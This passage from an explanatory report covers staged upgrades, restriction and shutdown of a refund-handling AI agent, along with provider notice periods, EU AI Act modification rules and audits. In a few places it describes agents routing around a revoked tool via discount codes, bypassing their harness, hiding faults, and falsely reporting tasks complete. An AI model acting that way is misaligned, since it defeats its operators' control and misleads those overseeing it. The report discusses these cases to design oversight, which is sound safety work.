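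The 24 faulty candidates represented only eight distinct faults. Qin and colleagues planted the same eight in each of three robot skills, with identical scores across the skills, so the screen effectively caught six of eight faults. In the published scores, no candidate failed because of the recovery measure. Screening stopped only 9 of the 24 candidates when the researchers loosened the thresholds by 10 percent, and all 24 when they tightened them by 10 percent.

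A separate experiment put the whole process through six rounds of upgrades in each of 15 simulated runs.

| Result in the final round | Never upgraded | Replaced immediately | Staged process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Task runs that broke or nearly broke a policy | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Unsafe activations could stay at zero despite the gaps in screening because the measure includes only versions that become active and then cause unsafe execution. A faulty candidate that passes the screen is not counted if the sandbox or shadow mode stops it, or if monitoring leads to its withdrawal before it does harm. Qin and colleagues report that the later stages caught the marginal candidates, but they give no count for each stage.

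The staged process had no unsafe activations, but some rules were still broken, as the last row of the table shows. By the same formula as for the 300 runs, 15 clean results out of 15 would still allow a true unsafe activation rate of up to 18 percent. The staged process's success rate was only 1.9 points higher than with no upgrades, compared with 7.4 points for immediate replacement, though these differences could be noise.

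The sandbox found 60 percent of the regressions detected before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40 percent, including unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. When the researchers disturbed the robot's sensors and movements after activation, only about 80 percent of rollbacks restored safe operation, even in a simulator that can reset a robot instantly.

A further test used three sets of rules, from relaxed to strict, with the strict rules meant for robots working near people. The process stopped every faulty candidate, but the paper also reports "false accept" rates of 54 to 64 percent, which is impossible if no faulty candidate got through. These figures seem to count wrongly rejected updates, since the paper explains that stricter rules turn away some harmless candidates. If so, the process blocked more than half of the good updates, far more than the first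 screening result suggests.

### Restricting an agent that has drifted

Monitoring sometimes finds a fault long after an upgrade, or without one. The operator then has more options than continuing or stopping. Qin and colleagues let their monitor continue, restrict the new version, refer the problem to a person or roll back. For the refund agent, restrictions could take these forms:

- **Fewer permissions.** The agent loses access to a tool it has started to misuse, such as store credit.
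- **Smaller limits.** The harness lowers the maximum refund without approval from 200 dollars to 50. If most claims are small, most customers notice no difference.
- **Read-only work.** The agent looks up orders and prepares a recommendation, but cannot pay.
- **Human approval.** A person confirms each payment, or only the payments of the kind that went wrong.
- **A fallback model.** Another model takes over in the same harness. It needs its own test results.
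- **One function stopped.** Refunds wait for staff, while the agent continues to answer questions about deliveries.

A program can apply some of these restrictions automatically. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a company's customer-management system in which alerts trigger a circuit breaker, a switch that suspends an operation when measurements are abnormal.

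The shop should test each restricted mode before using it. An agent that has lost its refund tool but kept its old instructions may keep promising refunds. It may also look for another way to pay customers, such as a discount code worth the same amount. The instructions and permissions therefore have to change together, and the restriction has to cover every tool that can transfer value.

### Choosing a response

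The right response depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm the fault could do. One possible set of rules for the refund agent looks like this:

| Evidence | Small, repairable harm, such as curt replies | Costly but limited harm, such as excessive refunds | Severe or permanent harm, such as leaked customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: a few complaints or one unusual day | Continue and check more conversations | Lower the refund limit and review a sample | Require approval for the affected action |
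| Moderate: an alarm from a test designed for repeated use | Pause the wider release and retest | Require approval or switch to read-only work | Stop the affected function |
| Strong: a violation in the log or a fault that engineers can reproduce | Correct the instructions or roll back | Roll back or use the fallback, then correct the payments | Stop the function at once, or the whole agent if the fault may spread |

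The threshold for action is lower on the right because waiting for stronger evidence of a data leak may mean waiting until the data has leaked. For financial harm, a rough calculation can help. If there is a 10 percent chance that a fault will pay out 5,000 dollars a day by mistake, the expected loss is 500 dollars a day. Spending 300 dollars a day on approvals is then worthwhile until the shop knows more, provided the reviewers would catch most of the errors.

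The shop should write these rules before the upgrade. Lonkar proposes assigning each change a risk level in advance, which then determines the size and length of the canary, the approvals required, and who may order a rollback. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch can decide after an alarm that the risk was small.

### The costs of caution

Caution also delays useful updates. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a program that could retrain a model, alert a person or roll back, using 13 data streams and conventional machine-learning models. When the experiment penalized retraining no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary and rollback gave better overall results on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full program beat three simpler policies on the same four streams. But the experiment penalized every wrong prediction equally. Skipping the canary makes sense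 when mistakes are small and equally bad, but much less sense when one mistake can expose a customer's data.

Thresholds are also hard to set. Chishti and colleagues warn that strict thresholds cause many false alarms and lenient ones hide real regressions, and they chose their own by intuition. At the shop, a false alarm may slow refunds for everyone or prompt a return to a model that handles complaints less well.

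Requiring human approval can quickly create more work than the available reviewers can handle. If 600 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests lead to a refund and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 20 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the canary's 30 refunds takes one hour. An alarm that triggered mandatory approval for every payment would overwhelm a team staffed for the canary. The shop can reduce the load by sending reviewers only the larger or unusual refunds and letting the rest wait.

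Waiting is itself dangerous when the update is a security fix. While a version that resists a new attack spends six days as a canary, 95 percent of requests still go to the vulnerable version. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* describes a system that releases new detections directly into production, since they run next to the existing ones and can't disrupt them. The shop could likewise fast-track a rule that only blocks more payments, because the worst result is a delayed refund. If the fix requires a new model, the shop can lower the refund limit to reduce losses while the tests continue.

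After a rollback, the program built by Sadeghian and colleagues waits before trying again, and the length of the wait depends on the cause. If the cause was an ordinary drop in quality, a severe problem can end the wait early. If the cause was corrupted data, even a severe problem can't shorten the wait, because retraining on bad data would reproduce the fault. The program then waits until the data recover or a long time limit expires. Similarly, a shop whose payment service returned wrong amounts for a day should repair the records before using them to judge another version.

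### When to stop the whole agent

A full stop is right when the shop can no longer reliably restrict the agent. This could happen if the agent has found a way around the harness, an attacker has obtained the agent's passwords, or the log has failed and nobody can see what the agent is paying. A full stop is also right when severe harm is continuing and engineers can't tell which function is responsible. Qin and colleagues note that monitoring, rules and rollback can all fail, and when uncertainty is high, they recommend restriction or human review over silently continuing.

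The shop should stop the agent by revoking its access at the payment service and the order database. Telling the model to stop would rely on the model, which may be at fault, and a block in the harness would not help if the agent had already bypassed it. Staff also need a list of unfinished cases so that they don't pay a customer twice or forget to pay one who was promised money.

Stopping a service can harm the people who depend on it. Customers can usually wait a day for a refund, but if an agent passes on urgent messages in a hospital, staff may need to be ready to take over before anyone switches it off.

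## When must a changed system be assessed again, and who must give notice?

A shop can test an update in stages only if it knows the update is coming. An approval describes the agent as it was on one date. If the shop ran the model on its own machines, the approval would stay accurate until the shop changed something. With a rented model, the provider can make the approval out of date on any day without any sign in the document, and the shop is still responsible for what its agent does.

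### What providers promise

Facchini also compared how much notice companies give before they retire a model, using public documents and terms as of 29 October 2026. The table covers generally available models, not previews.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialized variants | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
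| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI (host of DeepSeek's models) | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice that their own policies specify. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. Google gave the longest notice, although it doesn't promise any.

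The stated notice periods appear in documentation that each company can edit at any time. Anthropic's 60 days do not appear in its commercial terms, which allow it to end the contract on 30 days' notice. Google's terms let it discontinue any programming interface without liability. Mistral's terms require reasonable notice before it discontinues a service but do not specify how many days. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, so customers can leave but have no right to keep the model they tested. Only one person coded the documents, with help from a language model, and large customers may negotiate better terms.

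These notice periods also apply only to retirements, not to version drift, and OpenAI does not give dates for the infrastructure changes that can cause drift. The shop could therefore get six months' notice of a retirement but no notice of a new safety filter.

Facchini proposes that contracts include notice and stability clauses, and that every response identify the model version that produced it. Version labels would expose a redirect like Google's but might not reveal subtler changes, since the results for claude-fable-5-1 shifted within five weeks under the same label.

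### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and has strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. (Here, "provider" means the company responsible for the whole system, which may rent its model from someone else.)

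Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The definition does not depend on the size of the change, so even a large change can fall outside it if the provider planned for it.

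The refund agent would probably not be high-risk. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer service agents in that category only if they contribute to decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. But suppose the shop also buys a hiring agent that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank CERRE produced with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, discusses a similar case. The table applies the definition to three kinds of update.

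| Change to the hiring agent | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded model | The assessment covered such upgrades, and the new model performs within the tested limits | An unplanned upgrade makes the rankings less accurate, so the agent may no longer comply |
| Edited prompt | Clearer wording leaves the rankings within the tested limits | A new instruction tells the agent to rate current employees for promotion |
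| New tool | The agent gets a calendar tool that the assessment covered | The agent gets an unassessed tool that judges applicants from video recordings |

Many real changes fall between these columns. In one of CERRE's examples, the personnel department uses a setting the vendor provided to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk to applicants may change. A prompt edit that makes the agent stricter is hard to classify for the same reason. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

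If the shop makes the substantial modification, it may become the system's legal provider and take on the provider's duties. If the vendor replaces the model, it has to decide whether to repeat the assessment. The vendor must also monitor a high-risk system throughout its life, but Facchini found no notice period in the Act for changes to the system's model. The vendor may therefore have to respond to a model change that nobody was required to tell it about.

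These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

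### Drift without an update

The definition is easiest to apply when someone makes a change on a particular day. Nannini and colleagues separate three situations in which an agent's behaviour changes during use. If the agent chooses among documented tools in ways the provider tested, the behaviour is part of the approved design. If the agent retrains itself on customers' conversations, the result may be a substantial modification unless the assessment covered that learning. The hardest case is an agent that gradually builds up memory or combines its tools in ways nobody foresaw.

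EU product law was not designed for agents that drift gradually. Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules, a software update creates a new product if three conditions hold: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate; it creates a different hazard or a higher risk; and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. If an agent drifts for six months on the same server, there is no obvious date on which to apply this test.

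Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully enter the EU market if its provider cannot trace its drift. This is their interpretation of the Act's general requirements on oversight, accuracy and logging, not a court ruling. In April 2026 they treated those requirements as already binding, so their conclusion now matters mainly for the later dates. They also cite Rath's work as empirical evidence that drift can be measured, although its data came from simulations.

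Their practical advice does not depend on the legal conclusion. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tool list, memory and rules at set intervals, and comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline. Drift beyond a set threshold should trigger a reassessment, and a written procedure should determine whether the change counts as substantial. Without these records, a provider cannot tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs.

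### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan when applying to market a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan.

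The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device is sold, whereas the vendor of a hiring system will usually carry out the EU assessment itself. CERRE notes that vendors can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition avoids repeated assessments but requires more evidence at the start. A vendor that assesses itself may be tempted to cover more than it has tested.

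A company that rents its model cannot describe what the provider's next model will do, but it can specify which results the new model must achieve. For the refund agent, a plan might allow any model upgrade that keeps the order-lookup rate at 98 percent, causes no hard violations in a fixed set of tests, and changes the share of claims granted by less than two percentage points. The plan could exclude higher refund limits and any new tool that can pay customers.

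Even a well-tested planned change can cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first vendor updates its system under a declared plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The estimates now have a different meaning, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors tested them. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination may be less safe. An agent that relies on other companies' tools can have the same problem. A change plan should therefore list who uses the system's output and require the vendor to tell them about updates.

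### Yearly audits and reviews triggered by events

New York City ties reassessment to the calendar. Its Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, requires employers to have an outside auditor check their AI hiring tools for bias. Facchini notes that the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but it has no connection to when the model changes. If an auditor had checked a tool based on gemini-3.7-flash on 1 October 2026, Google's redirect would have put another model behind that name a week later, yet the audit could have remained formally valid for almost twelve more months.

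Facchini recommends repeating an audit when a provider announces a retirement or redirect, or when a model's fingerprint changes. Another option is to audit a whole class of models, because a bias they all share will remain when one model replaces another. In Facchini's experiments, the preference for elite universities persisted, but its size varied widely between models. An employer could therefore learn from a class audit to expect a bias, but not how strong it is in the current model.

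Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose combining scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. They write about independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, but the method could also suit a business that uses an agent. Auditors would state the assumptions and conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding would lapse automatically if an important assumption failed. They would examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals, and carry out an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's responses and settings.

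For the refund agent, a finding might record that the agent looked up orders first in 98 percent of test runs with a specific model, instruction hash and set of tool definitions. If the hash changed, the record would mark the 98 percent figure as out of date. The harness could then require human approval for refunds until someone repeated the test.

This would prevent staff from accidentally relying on an old result, but only if the system could detect the change. An unannounced change to the payment service would not alter any recorded condition. A periodic audit is still useful because it can reveal changes the system missed. Brundage and colleagues present a proposal rather than a trial, so it is unclear how often findings would lapse in practice or how much work this would create.

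### Keeping the safety argument current

After a test is repeated, someone still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power record the reasoning for such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For the refund agent, one claim might be that customers cannot obtain more than 200 dollars without approval. The evidence would include tests of the payment gate, and the argument would explain why no payment can bypass the gate.

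Traditional safety cases assume that engineers can freeze the approved design until the next planned change. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption fails when an outside company can update the model without the system owner's control. They propose reusable patterns for safety cases, including a "continuous evolution" pattern for updates and redeployments. Their approach links claims to live measurements and updates the case after each round of design or testing. Independent reviewers would check the case, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that regulators could trace changes.

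The links matter more than the automatic updating. If the shop adds a store-credit tool, engineers should be able to follow the links to the argument that every payment passes through the gate, because that may no longer be true. Software that only replaced last month's test results with this month's could produce an up-to-date document whose argument no longer holds. A person should therefore approve any change to a claim or an argument, even if software collects the evidence.

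Reassessment also has to cover what the agent has accumulated since its approval. An agent may store notes about customers, learn new skills or retrieve documents that somebody has tampered with. Runtime assurance is the principle that an agent's stored state and actions must keep the properties that testers validated, even as its inputs and surroundings change. Developers can check new information before it enters long-term memory and save copies of that memory so that operators can restore an earlier version. Operators can isolate sessions and decide in advance which measurements should lead to intervention.

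The principle also requires drift detection to run independently of the agent. An agent that misinterprets its task may report by mistake that everything is normal, and a compromised one may hide the problem. Nannini and colleagues cite deployed agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. For refunds, the monitor should read the payment service's records instead of relying on the agent's report of what it paid. The monitor may belong to the agent's developer, a cloud company or an outside specialist. If the monitor uses a language model, it should preferably be a different model from the agent's.

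### Which changes need a full reassessment

Developers can reasonably object that agents change too often for anyone to reassess every change. Suppose the shop edits its prompt weekly, its tools change monthly and its model changes quarterly, for a total of 68 changes a year. Detecting a fall in order lookups from 98 to 95 percent takes about 585 runs of the new version, so testing every change would take nearly 40,000 runs a year. The runs would cost about $1,200 at roughly 3 cents each, as in Bhardwaj's simpler experiments, or $200,000 to $600,000 at the $5 to $15 he estimates for complex work. Two days of expert review per change would add 136 working days.

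CERRE also warns that if the legal threshold for a change of purpose is very low, a company whose HR staff occasionally use a general chatbot to compare applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. Such a low threshold would burden many ordinary users and might lead companies to postpone useful updates, including security fixes.

Thresholds for reassessment based on impact are better than exemptions for changes that look small, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic found, for example, that a short instruction about word limits made Claude Code worse. But nobody can measure a change's impact without some testing, so the shop could run a quick automatic test after every change and reserve a full reassessment for certain events and test results.

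| Event | Minimum response | When to reassess fully |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reword the agent's greeting | Run automatic tests of the main rules | If a result falls outside the approved range |
| A tool's owner rewrites its description | Read the new text and run the tests | If the tool can do something new or a result falls outside the range |
| The provider replaces the model | Keep the old model in use while testing, if possible | Always, because the measured compliance rates have lapsed |
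| The agent gains another way to pay customers | Block the new tool | Always, before anyone enables it |
| A monitor raises an alarm that nobody can explain | Reduce the refund limit and investigate | If the change persists |

The automatic tests should use the approved version as their fixed reference. They will still miss rare failures, so the shop should base its response on possible harm as well as test results. A new payment tool needs a full review even if it passes every automatic test.

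Whoever sets the thresholds can set them so loosely that no change ever triggers a review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. A shop may not be able to afford an outside auditor for its refund agent, but it can have the thresholds set by someone who is not responsible for launching the update.
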